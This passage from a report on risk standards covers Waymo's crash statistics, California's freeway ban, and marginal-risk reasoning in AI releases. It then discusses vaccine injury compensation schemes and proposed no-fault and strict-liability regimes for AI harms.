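Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on simulation. According to the JRC, they can simulate many variations of dangerous situations and weight each by how often it occurs on real roads, or replay recorded trips with new software. They can also break a rare failure into more common ones. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when its camera and radar both miss them, and each sensor misses one pedestrian in 3,000. If the two fail independently, the car misses one pedestrian in nine million, and engineers can check each sensor with a few thousand encounters. As with the layers of protection on a driverless factory vehicle, this estimate is far too low if the same fog makes both sensors fail.

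### Waymo's record on city streets

The best evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, an American taxi company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with those it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places.

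| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These rates amount to about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Waymo counts every crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault.

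The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, and cover passenger vehicles on the same types of road. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary so much by place. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 2.49 in Los Angeles, so comparing a San Francisco taxi with the national average would be misleading.

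Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, which is reasonable because Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. No plausible error in the estimate of unreported crashes would remove the advantage.

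A smaller study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), independently reached a similar result. The researchers took the crash reports that companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only the crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. The result for all crashes varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

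The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The public evidence for a positive risk balance therefore comes almost entirely from one firm, which publishes its mileage voluntarily and could stop.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in the calculation above, but they do not settle the question of deaths. The company counts deaths as serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to test them separately. The American death rate is also the wrong comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's results cover only city streets. Quartz (2026) points out that the cars are also confined to roads the company has already mapped.

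The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show whether Waymo meets the British standard. Waymo acknowledges that it has no mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers. But with a crash rate 82 per cent below the average, Waymo would still crash about 73 per cent less often than the careful drivers in the hypothetical city above, who crash two-thirds as often as the average driver. Insurance claims over 25 million miles offer a partial check. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the gap.

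### Why California closed its freeways to Waymo

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to keep its driverless cars off the state's freeways. The cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and the department considered this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

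Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. The same month, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. To return to California's freeways, it must show the department that its cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond to them safely.

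Waymo had already tried to fix the problem before the incursion in November. After incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May, it stopped using freeways in several cities and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

The order does not contradict the safety record, because Waymo's published results exclude freeways, where a car that enters a construction zone may be travelling at more than twice the speed of a car on a city street. The company says that it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. The department could not wait until enough people had died to give a reliable rate, so it had to judge from near misses. A near miss that happens again after a repair is fairly strong evidence that the company does not yet understand the fault.

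Human drivers also enter construction zones, and sometimes kill workers there, without losing access to the freeway as a group. A fair application of the relative standard would compare the rates for human drivers and Waymo's cars. But police can stop one reckless driver without restricting everyone else. Waymo's cars run the same software, so the department could not remove the risk by stopping one car.

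### What an average hides

A lower total can include accidents that would not have happened before. Over the same mileage as Waymo's cars, human drivers would have had about 169 rear-end injury crashes, about a sixth of their total. Waymo's cars had 88, almost half of theirs. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. If Waymo's cars replaced all human drivers in a city, there would be far fewer crashes but a different mix of them, and road designers and emergency services would have to adapt.

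The people who get hurt may also be different. If a change cuts injury crashes from 1,020 to 180, some of the 180 may involve people whom a human driver would have avoided. In that case, the change prevented more than 840 of the original crashes but also caused new ones. The two victims of the Aschaffenburg accident may be an example, since the car might never have reached them without its lane-keeping system.

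The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also discussed how to program a car for an unavoidable crash. It thought programming a car to injure as few people as possible could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally. Nobody would know beforehand who would be hurt, so the rule would be in everyone's interest, as with compulsory vaccination. But the commission rejected programming a car to sacrifice one identified person to save several others.

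A regulator who applied the same condition to licensing would look at the results for each group as well as the total. Waymo does fairly well on this test. Compared with human drivers, its crash rate was 93 per cent lower for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 per cent lower for those that injured cyclists, and 82 per cent lower for those that injured motorcyclists. The data do not show road workers separately, though they were the people most exposed to the fault on the freeways. We cannot tell from the average whether their extra risk would be fair if other people gained more than they lost, because that is a moral question.

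Shared software also makes failures more likely to happen together. Suppose a city has a fleet of 4,000 driverless cars, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance a day of a serious crash. If the crashes are independent, the fleet will have about 15 a year, spread over many days and places. Now suppose instead that the cars have no serious crashes except once every ten years, when a faulty update makes 146 of them crash on the same morning. The yearly average is the same, but the faulty update would overwhelm the city's hospitals and might end public support for driverless cars, and nothing in the nine years without crashes would have revealed the risk.

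This is the same distinction as between individual and societal risk. It also undermines the confidence calculation, which assumes deaths are independent. A hundred million safe miles show that the software copes with the situations it has encountered, but they are much weaker evidence about a situation that every car will handle badly in the same way, such as a new type of road sign.

### Do people demand more from machines?

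When the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked about three possible safety standards for driverless cars, every respondent agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In a later consultation, 56 per cent of respondents supported holding the cars to the standard of a competent and careful driver, and 39 per cent opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

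People who answer government consultations are not typical of the public, and the research that the Department for Transport describes among more ordinary participants found milder views. People in six workshops moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average. In a survey by DG Cities, a consultancy, safety was not a priority for many respondents, but a standard above that of careful drivers could significantly increase support for the cars.

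In its guidance, the JRC says manufacturers may take into account the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and it suggests tightening the acceptance criteria over time. None of this establishes how many times safer a machine has to be, but it suggests that merely matching the average driver would not satisfy many people.

They have good reason to want more. Someone who never drives after drinking and never looks at a phone behind the wheel already has a lower risk than average, and would be giving that up for a machine that only matches the average. People may also object more to a danger they cannot influence, and a passenger in a driverless taxi has to trust the software to slow down in the rain.

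The argument against stricter standards is that delay also causes deaths. If cars only 10 per cent safer than human drivers did all the driving in the United States, they would prevent roughly 3,700 deaths a year. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that introducing slightly safer cars early prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Waymo benefits from that conclusion, which also depends on the early cars really being safer. The mileage calculation shows that this is hard to know at the start. Still, a regulator who rejects a car somewhat safer than today's drivers is accepting the deaths those drivers will cause.

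### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

AI developers often apply a relative standard of their own. They judge a system by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a chosen baseline, rather than by its total risk. The baseline might be a search engine, a textbook, the company's previous model or a model a rival has already released. Suppose a chatbot can explain how a dangerous bacterium spreads. If anyone could find the same explanation with a search engine in ten minutes, the chatbot adds very little risk, even though the information could help a terrorist.

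The reasoning is sound for a single decision. Withholding a model that makes no difference to the danger protects nobody and deprives people of any good it would have done. The reasoning becomes a problem when developers repeat the decision, each time using the latest models as the baseline.

Suppose the chance of a serious biological attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and companies may release any model that raises the current risk by no more than 10 per cent. After the first release the risk is 1.1 in 1,000. The next company starts from there, and so on. After ten releases, the risk is

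1.1^10 ≈ 2.6 in 1,000

and after twenty it is about 6.7 in 1,000. Every company has obeyed the rule, but together they have multiplied the danger almost sevenfold. If they had all measured from the original level, the second release would already have failed.

Manufacturers of self-driving cars mostly cannot lower the standard they are held to, because the baseline is human driving, which they do not control. If automatic brakes make ordinary cars safer, driverless cars will have to be safer too. With AI, the baseline gets worse as developers release riskier models, so the standard becomes easier to meet as the risk grows. Some companies also reserve the right to relax their own safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them.

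If two developers each have a model that could help build a weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve nothing while the other's remained available. Each model then has a marginal risk of zero, although withdrawing both would make everyone safer.

A relative standard can also fail to account for increased use of a system. Waymo argues that its service would cause more crashes overall only if it increased total driving by more than 80 per cent. This understates its case, because cars with 18 per cent of the human crash rate would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before crashes increased. Chatbots could easily exceed such a limit, because many of their answers replace nothing. If someone asks a chatbot about a symptom they would never have looked up or taken to a doctor, any harm from the answer is additional, however well the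 chatbot compares with a doctor.

Fixing the baseline at a particular date would have stopped the second release in the example, but a fixed baseline becomes harder to defend with time. Once dangerous knowledge is freely available, a company cannot make it secret again by holding back its own model, and might reasonably object to losing customers for no benefit. A limit on the total risk from all models would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to add up the risks across competing companies and decide whose model to refuse when the limit was reached. No developer has the information or the authority to do that.

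## Compensation without fault: vaccine injury schemes and their proposed AI versions

Permitted risk, ALARP, numerical limits and comparisons with human drivers all concern how much danger an activity may create. No-fault compensation pays people who are hurt even when the activity met every such standard, and it doesn't require proof that anyone did wrong. Its best-known use is for vaccines, which seriously injure a few people even when they are made perfectly and given correctly. Several legal scholars now want similar schemes for AI.

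### The liability crisis and the 1986 Act

By the 1970s vaccines had made diphtheria and pertussis (whooping cough) so rare in the United States that many parents worried more about the vaccines than the diseases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) describes how parents blamed the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP) vaccine for their children's disabilities. They filed only nine lawsuits against its manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales in damages. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

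The lawsuits did not work well for injured children either. Many people complained that even families with good claims found it too hard and expensive to win. Some parents were already refusing vaccines, and health officials feared that worries about compensation would deter more parents.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which set up the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. An injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the case without a jury. The program covers medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, and it pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays the lawyers, even when the claim fails, unless it was frivolous.

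The money comes from a tax on vaccines. The tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which helps run the program. The combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is therefore taxed at $2.25 per dose.

The program's Vaccine Injury Table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination the first symptoms must appear. If a listed injury began within the listed time, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, and the government has to prove that something else did. For any other injury, the claimant must show that the vaccine was more likely than not the cause. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a review by an American health policy organisation, counts 14 injuries on the table across 16 types of vaccine. Chronic arthritis, for example,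 is listed only for vaccines containing rubella, while shoulder injuries are listed for 15 of the 16 types.

In return for the tax, manufacturers got protection from lawsuits. A claimant may sue only after going through the program and rejecting its decision. Even then, if the manufacturer prepared the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings, it is not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable", which is close to a definition of residual risk. A manufacturer that contaminates a batch or hides a known danger can still be sued.

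### Bruesewitz and the question of a safer design

In April 1992, Hannah Bruesewitz, then about six months old, began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination. She had more than 100 over the next month, and doctors later diagnosed a seizure disorder and developmental delay. A special master rejected her parents' petition for compensation, though the program paid $126,800 towards their legal fees and costs. They then sued in Pennsylvania, arguing that the manufacturer, Lederle, should have designed a safer vaccine.

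The Supreme Court ruled against them six to two in 2011. The majority pointed out that a manufacturer could avoid almost any side effect by selling a different vaccine without the harmful ingredient. If a jury could fault a company for not doing so, no side effect would ever count as unavoidable. The majority therefore read the Act as barring all claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, would have called a side effect unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design could eliminate it without compromising the vaccine's cost and usefulness. The majority replied that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would be too much. British courts have faced a similar problem for decades, deciding without a formula whether the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate. But those cases usually concern precautions such as a tunnel wall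 or a machine guard, whereas a small change to a vaccine may protect some children from side effects and leave others open to the disease. In the majority's view, Congress had sensibly left such judgments to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses vaccines, and to a federal vaccine program.

### Claims, awards and delays

HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that people filed about 30,100 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. By then, the program had compensated 13,310 of them and dismissed 13,360. It had spent $5.67 billion, including about $650 million on lawyers.

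A petition takes two to three years on average, although the Act gives special masters only 240 days in most cases. About 3,400 petitions are pending. The program closed 1,307 in fiscal year 2025, and at that pace it would need more than two and a half years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another claim. KFF blames the delays partly on the law's limit of eight special masters.

Claims have also become less serious. In 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the table, and many adults now claim after a flu shot. The average award fell from about $1 million in 2010 to about $138,000 in 2025. Lawyers' fees and costs took 31 per cent of the program's spending in 2025, which is a lot for a scheme that Congress designed as a simpler alternative to litigation. But the program compensated 80 per cent of the petitions it decided that year, compared with 28 per cent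 between 2006 and 2015.

From 2006 to 2024, the program compensated 11,050 petitions filed in that period, while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses. That is about two compensated petitions per million doses, though HRSA's summary gives approximately one. Neither figure measures how often vaccines injure people. About 59 per cent of the compensated petitions were settled without the government accepting that the vaccine had caused the injury, and some people whom vaccines do injure never file a claim.

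### Who decides how many injuries are too many?

The program sets no acceptable rate of compensated claims, and nobody chose the figure of two per million doses as one. If the number of valid claims doubled next year, the special masters would have more work and the fund would pay out more, but nothing in the program would take a vaccine off the market.

The FDA makes that decision when it licenses a vaccine. It judges from clinical trials whether the protection is worth the side effects. The trials leave a good deal of uncertainty. Suppose a manufacturer vaccinates 30,000 people and none of them has a serious reaction. By the same calculation as for driverless cars, the true rate could still be as high as 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If doctors then gave 100 million doses, the vaccine could seriously injure 10,000 people without contradicting the trial. Manufacturers and doctors must therefore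 report side effects after a vaccine goes on sale, and the FDA can revoke a licence if it concludes that the vaccine is unsafe.

The FDA has no general numerical limit on vaccine risk that other fields could adopt. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court noted that the agency had never spelled out in its regulations how it decides whether a vaccine is safe and effective. The agency judges each vaccine separately, and a side effect that would be tolerable in a rabies vaccine might be unacceptable in a vaccine against a mild illness.

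The vaccine tax depends on the number of diseases a vaccine prevents, so a manufacturer that made its vaccine safer would pay the same tax. A tax that was higher for vaccines that injure more people could in principle act as a signal of risk. A dose of MMR vaccine carries three times the tax of a flu shot, yet from 2006 to 2024 the program compensated about 1.2 petitions per million doses of MMR and 3.1 per million doses of flu vaccine. The comparison is rough because flu claims are often for milder injuries.

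The vaccine compensation program works as well as it does because a separate institution has already decided which vaccines are safe enough to license. A country that created a similar fund for AI but had no equivalent licensing process would compensate victims without ever deciding whether AI was injuring too many people.

### Attempts to change the program

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said in 2025 that the program had sunk into inefficiency, favouritism and "outright corruption", but gave no evidence, according to KFF. He thinks the program is too restrictive and wants it to cover more conditions, including autism.

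Thousands of families filed claims with the program after reports, later found to be false, that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. The special masters heard the evidence in a joint proceeding and found no causal link, and the program then dismissed more than 4,300 petitions in 2011 and 2012.

The secretary can add injuries to the table or delete them by regulation, without Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. He must first consult an expert commission and allow 180 days for public comment. Some of his allies have proposed adding as many as 300 conditions. The fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025, enough for about 18,600 payments of $250,000. If the secretary added a condition as common as autism, vaccines would be presumed to cause it, and the money could soon run out.

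In October 2026 US health secretary Kennedy began a wider effort to document health problems that people report after vaccination. The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* says the effort includes a new research clinic and a proposal to pay doctors for reporting suspected injuries. More reports could reveal a side effect that trials missed. They could also mislead, because in a large population some people will fall ill after a vaccination by coincidence. Paying doctors will also increase the number of reports even if vaccines have not become more dangerous.

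The U.S. Congress' *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* (2025), a House bill, would remove vaccine manufacturers' protection from lawsuits, while a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would keep that protection and reform the compensation program. According to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Doggett's *New Bipartisan Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* (2026), the bipartisan bill would require at least ten special masters, raise the vaccine tax, give people five years instead of three to file a claim, and let people injured by COVID-19 vaccines use the program. It would also raise the $250,000 cap to $600,000, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker's *Rep. Smucker Introduces Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026). American prices have roughly tripled since 1986, so even the new cap would be worth less than the original one was.

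### Stricter schemes: pandemic vaccines and the United Kingdom

COVID-19 claims currently go to a separate American scheme, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program. Congress created it in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies, when companies might hesitate to supply something new for fear of lawsuits. It has no judges, and it doesn't pay claimants' lawyers or compensate for pain and suffering. Most claimants cannot sue afterwards.

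The results are very different from those of the main program. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) shows that by 1 June 2026 the program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, less than 2 per cent. Unless a table covers the injury, claimants need "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused it, and there is no table for COVID-19. The standard of proof explains only part of the difference. Nearly three-quarters of the rejected claims failed because the claimant missed the one-year deadline or did not send the required medical records. Of the 1,831 claims that were either found eligible or rejected because the claimant lacked proof or a covered injury, about 8 per cent succeeded.

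The health department has planned a COVID-19 table listing injuries for which causation would be presumed. In July 2026, CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program* that officials intended to propose the table in November and take comments until January 2027. One likely candidate for the table is myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines cause in rare cases, mainly in young men.

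The United Kingdom has a simpler scheme, under the Vaccine Damage Payments Act 1979. It pays a single tax-free sum, set at £120,000 in 2007, to people severely disabled by a vaccine. "Severely" means at least 60 per cent disabled, on a scale also used for industrial injuries.

| | Main US program | US countermeasures program | UK scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Manufacturers, through a tax on each dose | The federal government | The government |
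| How does a claimant show causation? | The program presumes it for listed injuries; otherwise "more likely than not" | Compelling scientific evidence, unless a table covers the injury | "More likely than not" |
| How much does it pay? | Medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering | Medical costs and lost earnings that nobody else has covered, or a death benefit | One fixed sum |
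| Can the claimant still sue the manufacturer? | Yes, after using the program, but not over the design | Rarely | Yes |

A fixed sum saves officials from having to estimate each person's losses, but an infant who needs care for 60 years gets the same as a pensioner. Someone whom doctors assess as 55 per cent disabled falls below the threshold for payment and gets nothing. The threshold limits what the government spends and does not imply that lesser injuries are acceptable.

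### Why pay, and what critics say

One reason for these schemes is solidarity. Vaccination prevents outbreaks only if most people take part, so the person who gets vaccinated also protects others. It seems unfair to leave the few who are injured by the vaccine to bear the harm alone. Whether compensating them makes it permissible to expose them to the risk is a separate question.

Governments also want to keep vaccines available. This was the main motive for the manufacturers' side of the 1986 bargain, and the near-collapse of the DTP market suggests that supply was at risk. A third reason is trust, since people may be more willing to accept a vaccine if they know they will be looked after if it harms them. That is plausible but hard to demonstrate. A compensation scheme can also damage trust, because opponents of vaccines can cite its payments as proof of harm even when the cases were settled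 without establishing that the vaccine caused the injury.

Critics of the schemes disagree about whether it is worse to compensate some people whose illness had another cause, as happens with a generous table, or to refuse some people the vaccine did injure, as happens under a strict standard. Strict standards lead to these refusals because medicine often cannot establish the cause of one person's illness. HRSA acknowledges that the main program's table reflects policy as well as science. This is defensible for compensation, where paying a few people too many does limited harm, but it makes the table a poor guide to which vaccines are dangerous.

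The other main criticism is that a company that never has to pay for injuries caused by its product has less reason to prevent them. In the American program, the flat tax and the bar on design claims both weaken deterrence in this way. The majority in *Bruesewitz* answered that the Act gives federal agencies the job of promoting safer vaccines. That answer depends on how well the agencies do the job, and it would have very little force in an industry that no agency licenses.

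### AI sandboxes and the state as insurer

Anyone designing a scheme for AI has to decide who will pay in, what will count as an injury and how claimants will show that AI caused it. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, starts with regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules and supervises a company as it tests a new product on real users. The company normally remains liable for harm, but an injured person may find it hard to argue that the company did wrong by not following a rule from which it was legally exempt. Tran proposes a state-backed, no-fault scheme modelled on the vaccine program.

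Tran's most distinctive argument for the scheme is that the state helps to create the risk by designing the sandbox and approving the test, so it is partly responsible for what happens there and should help to compensate the victims. Tran also argues that small companies, especially in poorer countries, could not afford to pay for serious harm, and that reliable compensation would increase public trust.

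Public money would pay for the scheme, unlike the vaccine scheme, which is funded by a tax on vaccines. Tran leaves open how much companies should contribute and whether victims could still sue. The paper defines a compensable injury only as harm that arises from the experiment. Claimants would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and Tran expects this to overcome the difficulty of seeing inside an AI system.

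If an AI tool in a sandbox rejects someone's loan application, the applicant does not have to show why the tool did so or that its developer was careless. They must still show that the decision caused a loss and that a human loan officer would have approved the application. The vaccine program eases this problem with its injury table, but AI has no equivalent. In a sandbox, however, the regulator can require the company to keep records, knows roughly who took part, and can stop the trial if too many people are hurt. A sandbox therefore at least resembles the combination of licence and fund that vaccines have.

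### Medical AI and the New Zealand approach

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system for diagnosing chest pain. The system gives a 76 per cent chance of condition A and recommends a treatment. The doctor follows the advice, but the patient has a rarer condition for which that treatment is dangerous.

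Under ordinary negligence law, the doctor might be liable because a specialist would have known better. That seems harsh when the hospital told the doctor to use the system and said it was more accurate than the average cardiologist. The patient could sue the hospital or the developer instead, but such systems are so opaque that the patient may not be able to find out which was at fault.

Holm and colleagues expect hospitals to adopt these systems when they make fewer errors than doctors, a relative standard like the one for driverless cars. Errors will still be common. They describe a system for detecting eye disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that was right 94 per cent of the time. If it read all the roughly 5,000 eye scans performed there each week, it would make about 300 mistakes, though doctors would catch some before they did harm.

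New Zealand's accident scheme, which Holm and colleagues use as their main example, avoids most of the argument about who was at fault. It began in 1974 and covers all personal injuries, and people it covers cannot sue for damages. Workers' levies and general taxation fund compensation for medical injuries. A patient qualifies if the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment, given the patient's health at the time. The patient with chest pain would have to show that the outcome was abnormal, but would not have to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the software was responsible.

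This proposal is the most workable because it doesn't need a definition of an AI injury. But a wider right to compensation costs more, which is the usual reason governments reject such schemes. Because nobody is blamed, hospitals and developers may also have less incentive to be careful. The proposal also depends on knowing what normally happens to patients with a given condition. Doctors know this for heart attacks, but asking a chatbot about a symptom at home has no ordinary outcome, and Holm and colleagues leave such direct use by patients out of their argument.

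In 2019 Yoshikawa, whom Tran cites, proposed universal no-fault insurance for personal injuries as a way to share the costs of AI. Like the New Zealand scheme, it would help people with physical injuries whatever the cause, but it would not obviously help someone whom a chatbot had falsely accused of a crime.

### Cars, chatbots and the price of a fund

Also in 2019, the American law professor Tracy Pearl proposed a fund to compensate people hurt in crashes involving self-driving cars. Cars suit this approach well because crashes are easy to recognise, the car's sensors record them, and insurers have long experience of valuing physical injuries. The cost is also fairly easy to estimate. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so if each crash led to $200,000 in payments, a levy of about 13 cents a mile would cover them. Companies with more crashes could pay a higher levy,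 which would preserve some of the deterrence that the flat vaccine tax lacks.

A fund for chatbots might not need much money either. If each of the 36,500 harmful answers a year in the earlier example led to a payment of $10,000, the fund would need $365 million a year. That is a tenth of a cent per request, which an AI company could probably afford.

The harder task would be deciding whom to pay. The vaccine table works because researchers can compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones, and because many of the injuries appear within days. A few chatbot injuries might fit a similar table. If someone asks about the dose of a medicine, gets a dangerously wrong answer and is in hospital with an overdose the next day, the saved conversation makes the cause fairly clear. It would be much harder to assess a claim that months of conversations had worsened someone's depression, or that bad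 advice had ended a marriage. A dishonest claimant could also coax a chatbot into a harmful answer and then ask for money.

A narrow table could still be useful if nobody mistook it for a full account of the harm. People with the injuries that are easiest to prove would get compensation, but the injuries left out might be more numerous.

### Harm that crosses borders

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks at harm in one country from AI built in another. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The patients may be able to sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer must also pay.

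International bodies set a precedent with the no-fault scheme they created for COVID-19 vaccines supplied to poorer countries through the Covax program. It offered compensation even in places with weak courts or armed conflict, and spared manufacturers from assessing their liability in each country separately.

Tran is more cautious about public money here than in the earlier paper. Governments had good reason to support vaccination in a pandemic, but private companies develop most AI for profit, and the products are not clearly a public good. If the state paid for injuries, companies would keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses. Tran therefore finds full state funding easier to defend where the government takes part in the activity, as in a sandbox.

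Nuclear power offers another model for sharing the cost of compensation. Under the American Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy private insurance, and the federal government guaranteed compensation beyond that coverage. Tran suggests a version for AI in which private insurers pay first, a national fund pays next, and governments jointly provide the final guarantee. Some insurers already cover losses from chatbot errors. The proposal is fairly clear about who would fund compensation, but Tran's paper surveys possible principles and does not specify which injuries would qualify or how victims would prove causation across borders. The nuclear scheme was also designed for reactors that regulators would license individually.

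### Strict liability as the alternative

Strict liability also removes the need to prove fault, but compensation comes from the company responsible instead of a common fund. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which the American non-profit published in July 2026 as a model bill for US states, would apply strict liability to the largest AI developers. The bill treats developing and releasing their most capable models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category in American law for activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives.

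Under the bill, a developer would be liable if its models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of damage to property. Deaths and injuries could come from a single disaster or add up over 12 months. The developer would be liable even if the model had acted autonomously or contrary to its design. If several large developers had contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Businesses that merely used the model would not be liable, and developers could not use contracts to pass the cost on to them.

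The 12-month rule addresses thinly spread harm. A chatbot with a billion users could cause 1,000 separate deaths a year within HSE's strictest limit on individual risk, which is ten times the bill's threshold. The bill removes arguments about fault, but causation remains as difficult to prove as before. Somebody would have to prove that the chatbot caused at least 100 of those deaths, and one bereaved family has no easy way to find the other 99.

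The threshold decides only when the bill's stricter rule applies, so victims of a smaller accident, even one that killed 99 people, would keep their existing rights to sue. A practical weakness is that the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance. A disaster large enough to trigger the stricter rule could also bankrupt the developer, leaving victims with valid claims but no compensation. The nuclear arrangement explicitly addressed this danger.

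Strict liability deters developers more than a fund does, because the developer itself pays. The deterrent is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the company owns, because its loss is limited to its assets. A fund is usually better for an ordinary victim, because it can pay a modest claim that no lawyer would take to court and doesn't depend on one company surviving.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

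The European Union has chosen a version of strict liability that covers ordinary injuries as well as disasters. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so someone who pays too much tax because of a chatbot's bad advice would need another kind of claim.

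Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. Tran sees the directive as a sign that lawmakers recognise how hard it is for people harmed by AI to prove their case. The EU never adopted the AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal for claims based on fault.

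In most cases, manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects they introduce later through software updates, which matters for AI models that change every few months.

Unlike the vaccine program and the American model bill, the directive requires a defect. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety "that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. The special masters never have to decide how safe a vaccine should be, because the FDA has already done so. A European court hearing a claim about a chatbot may have no such decision to rely on. When software that reads mammograms misses a tumour, the court can compare its error rate with that of radiologists. But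 if a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in ten million answers, the court will have to decide whether its users were entitled to expect fewer mistakes.

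## What justifies exposing people to a risk

A court that decides how much safety people were entitled to expect assumes that they have some claim against being put in danger. Philosophers have found that claim hard to state. Most people agree that we have a right not to be harmed. If we also have a right not to be put at risk, nearly everyone violates it daily, because driving to work or lighting a stove puts somebody in slight danger. But without such a right, it is unclear how someone wrongs a sleeping person by shooting at them and missing.

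### Is there a right not to be put at risk?

In her essay "Imposing Risks", the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She holds that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Each claim is plausible, but it is hard to accept both because she caused the death by turning on the stove. The first claim depends on what she could have known beforehand, and the second on what happened.

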